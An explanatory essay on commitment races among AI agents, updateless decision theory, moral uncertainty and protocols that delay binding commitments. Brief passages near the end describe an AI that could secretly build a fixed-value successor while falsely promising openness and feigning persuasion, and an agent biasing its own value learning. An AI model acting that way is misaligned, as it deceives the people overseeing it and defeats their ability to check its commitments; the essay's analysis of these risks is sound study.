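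An open-minded agent might also have reasons to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that redoing plans may take more computing power. Rivals may also find a closed-minded agent easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective. If so, a commitment race could push an agent to give up open-mindedness as well. Macé and colleagues leave the details to future work.

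### Racing to influence what others consider

Kokotajlo objects that this doesn't solve the commitment races problem. If agents revise their priors when they think of new possibilities, each can influence the others by doing something the others hadn't imagined. A rival could threaten an open-minded agent in some outlandish way, expecting the agent to add such threats to its prior, conclude that it should have planned to give in, and do so. Agents would therefore race to make outlandish commitments.

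The authors reply that this kind of exploitation is no worse than what a fully aware agent would have accepted. Rivals have an incentive to tell Alice only about possibilities she would have wanted to know about anyway. In return, she can safely go on thinking. The authors worry about agents that believe more thinking would weaken their position and so commit based on a crude prior. An open-minded agent doesn't have this reason to stop thinking, at least where thinking means becoming aware of new possibilities, because it will act on the prior it should have had.

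Kokotajlo still objected that an agent that gives in to a terrible threat, and wishes it had never existed, may also be doing what it would have planned if it had known the threat was coming. The authors answered that they meant something weaker. Alice plans as if she had known that some predictors might dare, not as if she had known that this one would.

How well this answer works depends on how Alice sets p. If she gives every newly imagined type the same probability as the normal one, p is 1/2, and any rival who can surprise her will win. If she instead estimates what fraction of opponents would dare regardless of her plans, one surprising move should affect her estimate much less. A predictor who dares only because he expects her to back down doesn't count towards p, because he would have swerved if she had been firmer. Kokotajlo accepts that a revised prior may be harder to influence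 than beliefs that respond to all the evidence, but he wants to see how much of the problem this solves. An early AI with little experience of other AIs might find p very hard to estimate.

He also doubts that an agent can work out what it would have committed to before it learned its situation, if it had been as wise then as it is now. If it imagines itself keeping too much of its present knowledge, it will remember that threats are likely and plan to give in to them, and if it keeps too little, it will make commitments that look stupid in hindsight.

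### Does a rational agent need to fear information?

Soto thinks there is an unavoidable trade-off. If Alice lets her choice depend on what a rival does, she can respond well to the rival, but the rival can use this to control her. Ignoring the rival's actions makes her harder to control, but she may do something very foolish if her prior was wrong. Soto argues that she can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because rivals can exploit that decision if the facts influence it, and otherwise she is still deciding from her prior.

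This is why he doesn't expect superintelligent AIs to escape commitment races just by being updateless. An AI willing to gamble on its early guess that others will back down could commit immediately, for fear of learning something that would weaken its position. If several AIs do this, they end up in conflict. He puts the chance that most superintelligences will easily avoid such races below 50 per cent.

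Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise this picture of updateless agents as afraid of information. On his account, updatelessness stops information from harming an agent. The agent can learn whatever it likes and respond as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant, except when a perverse opponent punishes it for having learned something, even though the opponent would lose by doing so.

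Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and conceded that he may have caricatured them as scared. In his view, the difficulty is that an agent must decide in advance, using only its prior, which facts will influence its actions. No general rule determines this choice, so agents with different priors may choose incompatible plans.

Yudkowsky seems right that Alice doesn't need to cover her eyes. If she has settled on daring, seeing the predictor dare won't change what she does. But this doesn't help if she settled on daring because she put p at 5 per cent when she should have put it at 50. She can learn all about always-daring predictors and still crash into one, because she has resolved not to let what she learns affect her choice. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't explain how an agent gets a prior good enough to rely on, and a commitment race leaves less time to find one.

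Soto also wonders whether very updateless agents would survive for long. When p is 5 per cent, always daring gives Alice a better average result than always swerving, but one meeting in twenty ends in a crash. If a crash destroyed her, she would have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty meetings. An agent that always swerved would survive, although Soto adds that rivals might take most of its resources.

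He sees open-mindedness as a way to find partial commitments that look good given current knowledge, but he doesn't think it removes the trade-off. A commenter replied that open-minded updatelessness can take into account any specific ways the agent knows staying open-minded could hurt it. If the agent knows of none, the commenter argued, it has no good reason to assume that staying open-minded will do harm.

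### Letting an agent correct its prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent that never updates may fail to learn things it needs to know. Suppose Alice's prior gave her a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there greatly reward anyone whose plan is to behave, everywhere else, like an agent that updates. Even when she finds herself on Earth, an updateless Alice refuses to pay the mugger, because her prior gives so much weight to the reward she would have received from the lizards.

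An updating agent would soon dismiss Lizard World, but no amount of evidence changes an updateless agent's prior. A narrower prior wouldn't easily solve the problem, because an agent needs a broad one to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior contains many strange possibilities. A commenter pointed out that these possibilities might cancel out, since some imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted everything would cancel.

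Demski's main argument is about uncertainty over the prior itself. Suppose people are building a superintelligent AI to act on their own prior. They have narrowed it down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, but the AI could find out. If it gave the two equal weight forever, the result might be catastrophic according to the correct one, so they should clearly let it find out and act on the answer. Demski thinks people are in a similar position. They don't yet know which starting beliefs they endorse, so they should be willing to change their prior as they work this out.

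A critic in the post's imaginary dialogue objects that an agent that updates would want to make itself updateless. Demski replies that, as far as he knows, nobody had proved that an updateless agent would choose to stay updateless either. He thinks one with a broad and ignorant prior would probably modify itself too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched some basic results in *Understanding Trust* on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

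Demski also suggests that an agent could be updateless up to a point. Suppose Alice has $500, and the stranger visits five times about the same coin, asking for $100 each time. Each payment would have earned her $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. Paying all five times maximises her average winnings but leaves her with nothing. Demski instead treats the two outcomes of the toss as two parties bargaining over her plan, and uses the Nash solution, which here maximises the product of her final wealth in each. Paying twice gives $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million and paying five times gives zero, so she pays twice.

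In the comments, Soto praised the post but said that it still tried to get the benefits of two conflicting policies. Soto argued that nobody can tell in general which changes to a prior are safe, because a rival might punish the kind of change that Demski recommends. Paying on two visits and refusing on three gets Alice some of the benefits of each policy, but she still has to choose between them on any single visit. Demski didn't see this as a disagreement, because he was proposing a mixture over many visits.

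In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) turns the bargaining idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how well each would do if the agent updated. Among the plans that do better than this for every hypothesis, it picks the one that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains. Suppose Alice faces two muggings on one coin toss. In one, paying $100 on heads earns her $10,000 on tails, and in the other, paying $100 on tails earns her $10,000 on heads. If she updated on the result, she would refuse both. If she agrees to both, she gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. Unlike ordinary updatelessness, the rule can't sacrifice one hypothesis entirely for the sake of another.

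Demski acknowledges that the rule can get stuck. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, any gain under one is a loss under the other. A plan could produce gains under every other hypothesis and leave these two unaffected, but their gains of zero would make the product zero. The agent would then have no reason to prefer that plan to updating.

The rule wouldn't help Alice much against the predictor if she treated his two types as separate hypotheses. Swerving is already the best she can do against an always-daring predictor, so no bargain could improve her result under that hypothesis. She would swerve whenever he dared, however small p was, and every normal predictor would take advantage of her. If she put both types into one hypothesis, she would weigh them by their probabilities and again compare −10p with −1.

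## An updateless agent that does not yet know what it values

Alice changed her mind about what kind of opponent she might face, but she wanted the same things throughout. An agent that is unsure about ethics may want something quite different after it has reflected. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks this causes trouble for updatelessness. When an updateless agent chooses its plan from an earlier standpoint, it sets aside most of its knowledge but keeps its current goals. Ngo found this suspicious because, if the standpoint is so early that the agent doesn't know who or where it is, it's unclear how it could know what it cares about.

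### Paperclips and lollipops

In Ngo's example, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only lollipops. Suppose each has one unit of resources, and they are equally likely to be in World P or World L. In World P, a unit makes ten paperclips or one lollipop. In World L, it makes one paperclip or ten lollipops.

An AI that keeps its unit makes 10 of its own good in the world that suits it and 1 in the other, an average of 5.5. The two AIs could instead agree that each will hand over its unit in the world that suits the other. Each then gets 20 of its good in one world and none in the other, an average of 10.

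Now they discover that they are in World L, and the lollipop AI asks the paperclip AI for its unit. The paperclip AI would lose a paperclip by handing over the unit and get nothing back. If it is updateless, it hands over the unit anyway, for the same reason that Alice pays the stranger who tossed a coin. The deal is better for both AIs in advance as long as each world has a probability above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

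The deal works partly because neither AI minds what the other makes. Ngo says it would be crazy to give everything to an agent that wants to maximise pain just because pain turned out to be easier to make than pleasure. If one AI wanted pleasure and the other wanted pain, the deal would raise the average amount of each from 5.5 to 10, so an agent that thinks a unit of pleasure doesn't make up for a unit of pain should refuse the deal from the start.

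### One agent with two possible goals

Both AIs could judge the deal without deciding how many lollipops a paperclip is worth, because each valued only one of the two goods. Now suppose a single agent has one unit of resources. It doesn't yet know which world it is in or which good it will come to value, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Plan | Average paperclips | Average lollipops |
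|---|---|---|
| Make whichever good it comes to value | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Make whichever good is easy | 5 | 5 |
| Always make paperclips | 5.5 | 0 |
| Always make lollipops | 0 | 5.5 |

If the agent counts everything it might make, making the easy good is clearly better than making the good it comes to value. But it is better than always making paperclips only if five lollipops are worth more than half a paperclip. The agent can't use its values to decide this, because it hasn't formed them yet.

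Moral theories without a common unit raise the same difficulty. Variance voting, the rescaling rule described earlier, would count a paperclip and a lollipop equally here because the example is symmetrical, so the agent would make whichever is easier to make. In less symmetrical cases, the agent would have to choose a method of comparison before it knew which method it would endorse.

A paperclip may matter only if the agent turns out to value paperclips. In that case, making whichever good it comes to value gives it an average of 5.5 units that it cares about, while always making the easy good gives it only 5. It should therefore make the good it values, and it can work this out without comparing the two goods. It still has to compare them if what it does with one set of values affects what it would get with the other, for instance because a rival predicts its whole plan. The same is true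 if it has to choose before it knows what it values, as a commitment race might force it to do.

### Keeping the values held at the start

Ngo first considered having the agent choose both a plan and a rule for learning values from its earlier standpoint. He then realised that the agent would need some preferences to choose the rule, so he proposed that it go back to its earlier preferences too, including any about how its values should change, and choose the plan and learning rule that best satisfy them.

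The effect on moral uncertainty depends on those early preferences. One example is the AI with confidence 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B. If it began by wanting to follow whichever theory careful reflection supported, it can go on reflecting and act on the result. If it began by wanting a 60–40 compromise and had no view about changing its mind, it will pursue the compromise for ever, even if an argument later convinces it of B.

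Vladimir Nesov, who has long written about updatelessness, points out that early work on the subject assumed an agent's preferences were unchanging and separate from its knowledge. Deciding from an earlier state of knowledge was a way to preserve those preferences, and any later change in goals counted as a bug. That makes sense if the agent started with the right goals, but if it started out unsure, the change might be the result of its best moral thinking.

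### Treating moral conclusions as observations

Martín Soto suggested that the agent could keep the usual method by treating moral uncertainty as a kind of uncertainty about the world. It could aim to maximise an unknown quantity and treat paperclips and lollipops as possible means to it. Concluding that lollipops matter would then be like seeing how a coin landed, and the agent's original plan would already cover that case.

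But nobody can observe the unknown quantity directly. Ngo objected that the agent would need a rule for drawing moral conclusions from its experience, and Soto agreed. The rule could be very open-ended, such as running a copy of the agent that thinks about ethics, but the agent would have to choose it at the start.

Soto doubts this describes real agents, which build up their values slowly while their concepts and ways of planning are also changing. He thinks the unknown quantity hides this process inside the rule. He also worries that the agent would keep giving up resources for possibilities in which it cared a lot about something easy to make. Ngo replied that agreeing to some such deals doesn't mean agreeing to all of them. Soto answered that a pure expected-value maximiser must take every deal its beliefs favour, and that forbidding extreme beliefs would only move the problem.

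Moral conclusions may also differ in value from observations. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) examined the principle that learning moral truths helps people make better decisions, as learning facts about the world seems to. He found that this principle is inconsistent with the corresponding principle about facts. So an argument for gathering more evidence about the world may not carry over to ethics.

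An agent might also try to influence its own conclusions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that update a probability distribution over values as they receive new information. Such an agent can have a motive to interfere with the updating. Suppose the single agent finds itself in World P and judges its success by whatever it ends up valuing. It will score ten if it comes to value paperclips and one if it comes to value lollipops, so it has a reason to read only the arguments for paperclips.

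### When an updateless agent ignores what it learns

Even an honest learning rule can fail. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski imagines that people have narrowed human values down to either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and that a superintelligent AI could find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Any other outcome is worth nothing.

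An updateless AI first finds out what people value, because that is easily the best plan. Demski then supposes that the values are "nosy", meaning they also apply to possible worlds in which people value something else. People who value puppies, for example, care just as much about the puppies the AI would have made in a world where people valued rainbows.

| Plan | Average value, ordinary values | Average value, nosy values |
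|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out, then make what people value | 95 | 95 |

With nosy values, the AI always makes rainbows, even after learning that people love puppies. Changing the odds doesn't help much, because the value of finding out is always halfway between the values of the other two plans and so can never be strictly the best. Information about values that was worth 45 to the AI is now worth nothing.

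One could tell the AI to assume that values aren't nosy, but Demski thinks human values may well be. Many moral views seem nosy. For example, someone who thinks cruelty is wrong usually thinks it would still be wrong if she had been brought up to enjoy it.

Demski's remedy is to apply the bargaining rule described earlier, treating each possible set of values as a party. If the parties can't agree, the AI updates and makes whatever people turn out to value. In this example, any gain for rainbows is a loss for puppies, so no deal benefits both parties and the AI acts on what it learned.

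The same rule gives sensible answers for paperclips and lollipops. If both values are nosy, updating yields 2.75 of each good, so the parties agree to make whichever good is easy and get 5 of each. If neither is nosy, updating yields 5.5, so they agree to update. The agent doesn't need an exchange rate between the two goods, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units.

A commenter objected that if both values are indifferent to which world the AI is in, it should just make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this is right if people half care about rainbows and half care about puppies, but he thinks it is wrong if the 50 per cent is their credence about true values that they can't yet state. Agents in a moral commitment race are in the second position. The remedy can still leave people worse off, because if their true values are nosy and favour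 rainbows, they get 100 when they could have had 200.

### Starting from a less distant point

Nesov suggests that the agent decide as if it knew somewhat less than it does now, and plan only for the medium term. An agent that plans for all time from almost complete ignorance has far too many cases to consider, and will probably plan badly for the one it ends up in.

Nesov sees commitment races as the main difficulty, because in Chicken each side wants to decide from an earlier position than the other. But each side must also be able to compute its plan, and others can coordinate with it only if they can anticipate what it will do. Nesov thinks these needs could keep agents from deciding from the earliest positions. He hasn't shown where the balance between these needs and the pressure to decide early would fall, and for an agent facing a reckless rival it might fall very early.

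Time-limited commitments appeal to a morally uncertain agent because they limit how long a mistake can last. The foundation that wrote its view of hens into an unalterable charter risked losing up to 740,000 QALYs over twenty years. If it had bound itself for five years and then reconsidered, it would have risked at most 185,000.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a similar condition, under which an agent may disregard a fact for a while but must eventually act on it. Demski doesn't insist that every rational agent should meet this condition. An agent that met it would eventually stop paying a stranger who came back every week to collect on the same coin flip. Likewise, a paperclip AI in World L would hand over its resources for a while and then stop. A lollipop AI that foresaw this would presumably offer less in return.

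Some philosophers would reject the earlier standpoint altogether. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends the view that a person at two different times counts as two decision-makers for the purposes of rational choice. On this view, the earlier one can bind the later one if it has the means, but its intentions alone don't oblige the later one to do anything. He adds that in some of the cases people discuss, such as those where someone is imagined learning whether they will exist, there was never an earlier self.

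If DiGiovanni is right, the lollipop AI has a weak claim. A paperclip AI that has wanted paperclips since it was built was never in a position to make the deal, so it breaks no promise by refusing. An AI that started out unsure what to value is different, because it could have committed to the deal while it was still unsure. He accepts that it may be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance, but doubts that this reason covers every case to which people apply it.

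### Following the wisest version of oneself

DiGiovanni nevertheless thinks an agent might want to use an updateless procedure without accepting updatelessness as the standard of rational choice. In 2025 he proposed a broader form of open-minded updatelessness, crediting the idea to Jesse Clifton. This "really open-minded" form lets an agent revise its plan in light of new possibilities, better ways to set a prior, and any other refinement that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse.

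This could separate learning about ethics from learning which world the agent is in, which the race tends to mix up. Suppose a wiser version of the single agent would know that paperclips are what matters, but still wouldn't know whether it was in World P or World L. The agent could then make paperclips and also honour a deal with a lollipop AI. It would act on what it had learned about ethics while staying updateless about which world it was in, the fact that gives it a motive to break the deal.

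The agent has to spell out what "maximally wise" means, and DiGiovanni gives an example of how that could go wrong. An AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. It takes this to mean a version with its current hypotheses, principles for setting priors and picture of what exists. Later it comes to doubt Bayesianism, roughly the view that rational beliefs are probabilities that change by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. It no longer thinks in terms of priors, but its commitment refers to them, so it has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

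An AI could do the same in ethics. If it defined its wisest self as the one that had correctly divided its confidence between theories A and B, it could never act on a theory C. A broader definition makes this less likely, but a very broad one gives little guidance. DiGiovanni asks, but cannot yet answer, which kinds of reflection count as progress and which as manipulation or arbitrary drift, and what the simplest specification good enough to lock in would be.

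*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes deferring to one's idealized values as a robust strategy, whether or not morality has objective answers. People can do this without defining wisdom because they can revise their idea of it as they go, but an AI that wants to bind itself has to specify what it means by wisdom.

Time pressure makes this worse. DiGiovanni warns that an agent facing competition, or trying to avoid information that could be used against it, might lock in some decisions before it has worked out how to be open-minded. A commitment race could therefore do lasting damage even if every agent would have chosen a sensible specification given more time.

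### Three reasons to close one's mind

An AI that starts out open-minded might later want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this would happen only if at least one of three conditions holds, and even then it might not. They also leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values at all, so applying the conditions to moral views goes beyond what they claim.

Fixing values early could be the better choice if staying open-minded takes enough extra computing power. An open-minded AI might have to rework its entire plan whenever its moral views shifted. In the two-theory model, demanding a share and reflecting later was worth 0.8, while fixing values on theory A was worth 0.48. The extra computing would therefore have to use up more than two-fifths of the AI's resources to make fixing its values the better choice. The AI could also avoid most of this extra computing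 by reviewing its plan less often, without permanently fixing its values.

Another condition is that the agent expects openness to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. This condition fits moral views most directly, but a change of mind isn't enough to meet it. An AI with 0.4 confidence in theory B should be glad to end up believing B if good arguments persuade it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes the related point that Alice can expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they will be.

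The AI does risk being manipulated, or drifting into values that both theories condemn. If that would make its whole share worthless, it should fix its values on A when the risk is above 40 per cent, or above 10 per cent if its confidence in A is 0.9. An AI that is certain of A will see any change in its values as corruption, so the agents most likely to fix their values are those that had the least doubt at the start. A rival could exploit this by exaggerating the risk of manipulation.

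The remaining condition is that others treat closed-minded agents differently, for instance because the plans of such agents are easier to simulate. Ngo pictures a commitment as a part of the agent that keeps its vote in decisions but stops learning, like the anger of someone who reacts fiercely to a certain kind of mistreatment. Such a person is harder to mistreat in that way, but the anger remains even after better responses become available.

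For moral views, this condition matters only if the rival cares which theory the AI will end up believing. Otherwise the AI can commit to its demand and leave its ethics open. Staying open may also help the AI, because developers who could still shut it down might be much more willing to leave it running if it could be argued out of a mistake.

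## A compulsory waiting period before commitments bind

Agents in a commitment race could agree that no commitment will bind until some time has passed. *Boomerang*, a forum post responding to Kokotajlo's argument, works out detailed rules for such an agreement. In its version of Chicken, when a driver throws out her steering wheel, it flies back to her a minute later, and she has one chance to catch it.

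### The shared system and its first three rules

The protocol needs a shared system on which agents publish their commitments, such as the Ethereum network (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) or a powerful international body. The system has to give each commitment a publication time that everyone accepts. Committing there must also be cheaper, easier or more credible than committing elsewhere.

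The first rule makes every commitment tentative for a fixed period, after which the commitment can no longer be changed. If agents could end the period early, they would race to do so.

The second rule lets an agent withdraw its commitment during that period. The agent submits its final decision under seal before the freeze and reveals it afterwards. The seal is a hash, a code that anyone can compute from a message but nobody can feasibly reverse. The agent adds random characters to the decision before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash the few likely decisions and see which one matched. Lin, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2007) compare such schemes to sealed envelopes.

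Without the seal, agents would race to show each other their final decisions, because the first to do so would have a credible commitment before the freeze. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. If Alice tells Bob that she has decided to dare, he will probably cancel her commitment. The timing of the seal could also reveal information, because an agent that seals its decision at once has probably not changed its mind. The post suggests refusing sealed decisions until part of the period has passed.

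Under the third rule, an agent may make its final decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment freezes later. The post doesn't specify which race would follow without this rule, but each driver would probably try to be the first to rule out saying "I'll withdraw if you don't", because the driver who says it ends up yielding. Under the rule, the publication times determine which driver has to say it.

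### Alice and Bob with a returning steering wheel

In the post's example, each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10, and a driver who swerves loses 20. The tentative period lasts one minute, and the cars will meet after three minutes.

Alice throws out her steering wheel at 0:01. Bob doesn't notice in time and throws out his at 0:02. In ordinary Chicken they would now be certain to crash. Here, Bob seals a decision at 0:53 to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers, and Alice seals a decision at 0:55 to keep hers. Her commitment freezes at 1:01 and his at 1:02. Bob opens his decision at 1:04 and Alice opens hers at 1:07. The system makes her commitment binding and cancels his, so he swerves. She gets 10 and he loses 20.

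Bob could instead have sealed a decision to dare whatever Alice did. If she withdrew, he would get 10 with either decision. If she didn't, he would lose 100 by daring, instead of the 20 he would lose with the conditional decision. So the conditional decision is never worse for him. Daring regardless could help only if Alice expected it and backed down, but he can't prove he has chosen it because his decision is sealed. With these payoffs, Alice should keep her commitment unless she thinks there is more than a 27 per cent chance (30/110) that he will dare regardless.

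### A fourth rule for bargaining

The drivers have avoided a crash, but they chose their commitments with almost no thought. Suppose that at 0:37 Bob has a better idea. They could both stop, and he could publicly declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would lose only 1.

The first three rules prevent this deal. Alice would have to withdraw first, and Bob could then drive straight on. She can't make her withdrawal depend on his new commitment, because his freezes at 1:37, after hers.

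The fourth rule lets Bob give her that option and lets her reject it. She accepts, and at 0:55 she seals a decision to withdraw if Bob goes through with the deal. He seals his confirmation at 1:31 and opens it at 1:39. The system binds him to the deal and then cancels her commitment to dare.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare and crash | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Alice dares and Bob withdraws | 10 | −20 | −10 |
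| Both stop and Bob pays Alice | 11 | −1 | 10 |

Leaving out the fourth rule wouldn't start a new race, but the drivers would be stuck with their hasty first choices. Alice's right to reject the option matters because being unable to back down makes her commitment credible. If she couldn't reject it, Bob could weaken her position just by offering her a way out, and agents might compete to do this to each other.

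The rule does bring back the ultimatum game. The deal adds 20 to their combined payoff, but Alice gets only 1 of that. She could reject it and hope for a better offer, since Bob would gain by paying her anything less than 20. If she rejects an offer too late, he has no time to make another. The post suggests a deadline for offers and a short wait before anyone can reject one, so that both sides know which offer is the last. They might still disagree about what is fair, but failing to agree would leave them with 10 and −20 instead of a crash.

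### Is a revocable commitment worth anything?

A commenter objected that a commitment has power because the other player knows nothing can change it. If Alice can revoke hers, it is only a "meaningless statement of intent", and she would prefer a real one. A defender of the protocol replied that the order of the commitments still matters. Alice's commitment freezes before Bob's, so he has to adapt, and she would practically always keep hers. The right to withdraw mainly helps Bob, who committed only because news of her commitment hadn't reached him.

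The commenter answered that slow news isn't part of the standard problem, and neither are side payments. This seems fair. The protocol can prevent crashes caused by slow news or hasty thinking, but it can't stop a driver who dares despite knowing that Alice came first.

The waiting period also doesn't stop agents from hurrying. Under the post's proposal, agents are meant to race only once, at the very beginning, after which speed no longer matters. That first race might become fiercer, because agents risk little by publishing at once if they can withdraw after coming second. Alice can think during the next minute, but if she withdraws to publish something wiser, she loses her place.

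### Ways round the rules

According to the post, the hardest part of the proposal is keeping agents on the system. Everybody would need to use it because everybody else does. But agents can commit in many other ways. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts (pledges that take effect only if enough others join) as options AI agents could use. An AI might also alter its own code, as Kokotajlo suggested.

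Members could penalise anyone who commits elsewhere. But imposing a penalty burdens the member who does it, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. Penalties would work better against a commitment written into a contract than against one that rests on an agent's reputation. The post recommends starting with a few of the most important players, and starting soon, since an agent that already has an advantage in making ruthless commitments will oppose the rules.

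Reputation could also undermine the waiting period. If Bob becomes known for daring even when he comes second, future opponents may put the chance of his doing so above 27 per cent and withdraw. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this but would also destroy the good reputations that help agents trust each other. Giving new identities only to ruthless agents wouldn't work, because others would learn to treat any new identity as a sign of ruthlessness.

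An agent could also bypass the seal by using a proxy. Suppose Alice announces that she will dare and pays a trusted firm to add the random characters, seal that decision and submit it in her name. As long as the firm keeps the characters secret, nobody can use her announcement to cancel the commitment. Bob will believe her to the extent that he trusts the firm. The post leaves this problem open.

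A system that worked well might also make threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware becomes more profitable if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A waiting period wouldn't prevent such a threat, but it might give the victim time to find an alternative to paying.

### How long would values have to wait?

The two AIs that went to war over fairness committed many years before they met, so a waiting period of a minute, or even a year, would have ended long before either discovered the clash. An AI unsure about ethics would also need the period to last until it had finished reflecting.

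*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects estimates of how long humanity would need to reflect, which range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. An AI might think much faster than people, but some moral learning may depend on living with the results of a choice, and faster thinking wouldn't speed that up.

Even a long enough waiting period might not help much if an agent that changed its mind lost its place. Suppose the AI in the two-theory model publishes first, demanding 0.8 of the resources and fixing its values on theory A, and finishes reflecting before the freeze. There is a 60 per cent chance that it confirms A and keeps 0.8. Otherwise it comes to believe B, withdraws, falls behind its rival and gets 0.2. The commitment is worth 0.56 on average, only a little more than the 0.48 it would be worth with no waiting period. An open demand would still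 be worth 0.8.

The system could therefore set a short waiting period for demands and a much longer one for values, although a rival that cared how the AI used its share would probably object.

### Other proposals for delay

The first rule of *Boomerang* fixes the length of the wait in advance, because otherwise agents would race to end it. But nobody knows in advance how long moral reflection will take. *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a forum post about keeping humanity's options open, suggests starting with a short pause. The country that leads in AI could pause development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needs another month. The post also describes a global convention that has one month to write a constitution and might adopt a temporary one for a year. Reflection could then take months or thousands of years, as needed.

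However, each renewal is also a chance for the pause to end. If every monthly renewal had a 99 per cent chance of success, the pause would have only a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Longer extensions would mean fewer renewals, but a commenter worried that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions would amount to gradual lock-in. Another pointed out that people who want faster progress may oppose even a one-month pause if its supporters openly hope it will be extended.

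Some commitments can't wait, and for these an expiry date may be better than a delay. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, for example after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. A limit based on computation would suit AIs that can do centuries of thinking in a year. The essay cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

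Critics of the long reflection doubt that anyone could enforce a long delay, or safely end one. Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, points out that many small choices add up to changes that nobody can practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. He adds that people might grow used to a static world, and that if ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could make itself safe enough to begin without first making some of the major decisions it meant to postpone.

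Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who proposed the long reflection, said in a comment on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that Hanson was attacking a straw man. Ord said the proposal would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. That makes the delay easier to defend, but someone would still have to enforce it. Dai argues in the post that extra time isn't enough, because people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. A delay would help only if people used it to correct such flaws, and an AI that had inherited the flaws might have the same problem.

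### Checking that values are still open

A shared system can record the commitments that agents publish, but it can't show that they have made no others. An AI could secretly build a successor with fixed values, then promise to keep its values open for a century. To show that the promise was true, it would have to prove that it hasn't bound itself. This looks harder than proving that it has, which is the usual task in a commitment race, because a single hidden successor would make the promise false. Arguing with the AI to see whether its values can still change would be a weak test, since it could pretend to be persuaded. Forethought raises a similar concern about AIs with undetectable secret loyalties to particular leaders.

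An AI that fixes its values in secret gains no immediate bargaining advantage, but it could reveal this later, when its rivals have no time to respond.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how such secrecy affects restraint between two firms developing AI. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, they can hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement, because each has too much to lose. In between, either outcome is possible.

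Restraint becomes harder to sustain if each firm's progress stays hidden for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. For example, if safety advances at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, a firm that breaks the agreement can gain a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices.

Values might stay hidden for much longer. Forethought expects that rival countries would find it hard to hide a surge in AI development from each other's spies, but changing an AI's goals might take far less computing power and leave fewer traces. Rivals might therefore be unable to tell whether an AI had respected the waiting period. The AI would also have a weaker motive for restraint than the firms in the model, which both lose everything in a disaster. If it is already confident in its moral views, it sees little danger in fixing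 them and would have little reason of its own to wait.

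## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

An agent that won't wait can still make a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Shops do this when they promise to match any competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then wins no customers from the others, so every seller does best to charge the monopoly price, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out. Legal contracts work similarly, because a contract binds each party only if the other signs too. AIs might be able to make such commitments about almost anything, because one program can read another.

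### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Now suppose each player submits a program to play in their place, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) restates a solution that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. The programs match, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would meet a program that defects and get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, which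 makes the pair a "program equilibrium".

This kind of commitment removes the reason to hurry. A player who submits the program early concedes nothing, because the program cooperates only with a player who has made the same commitment.

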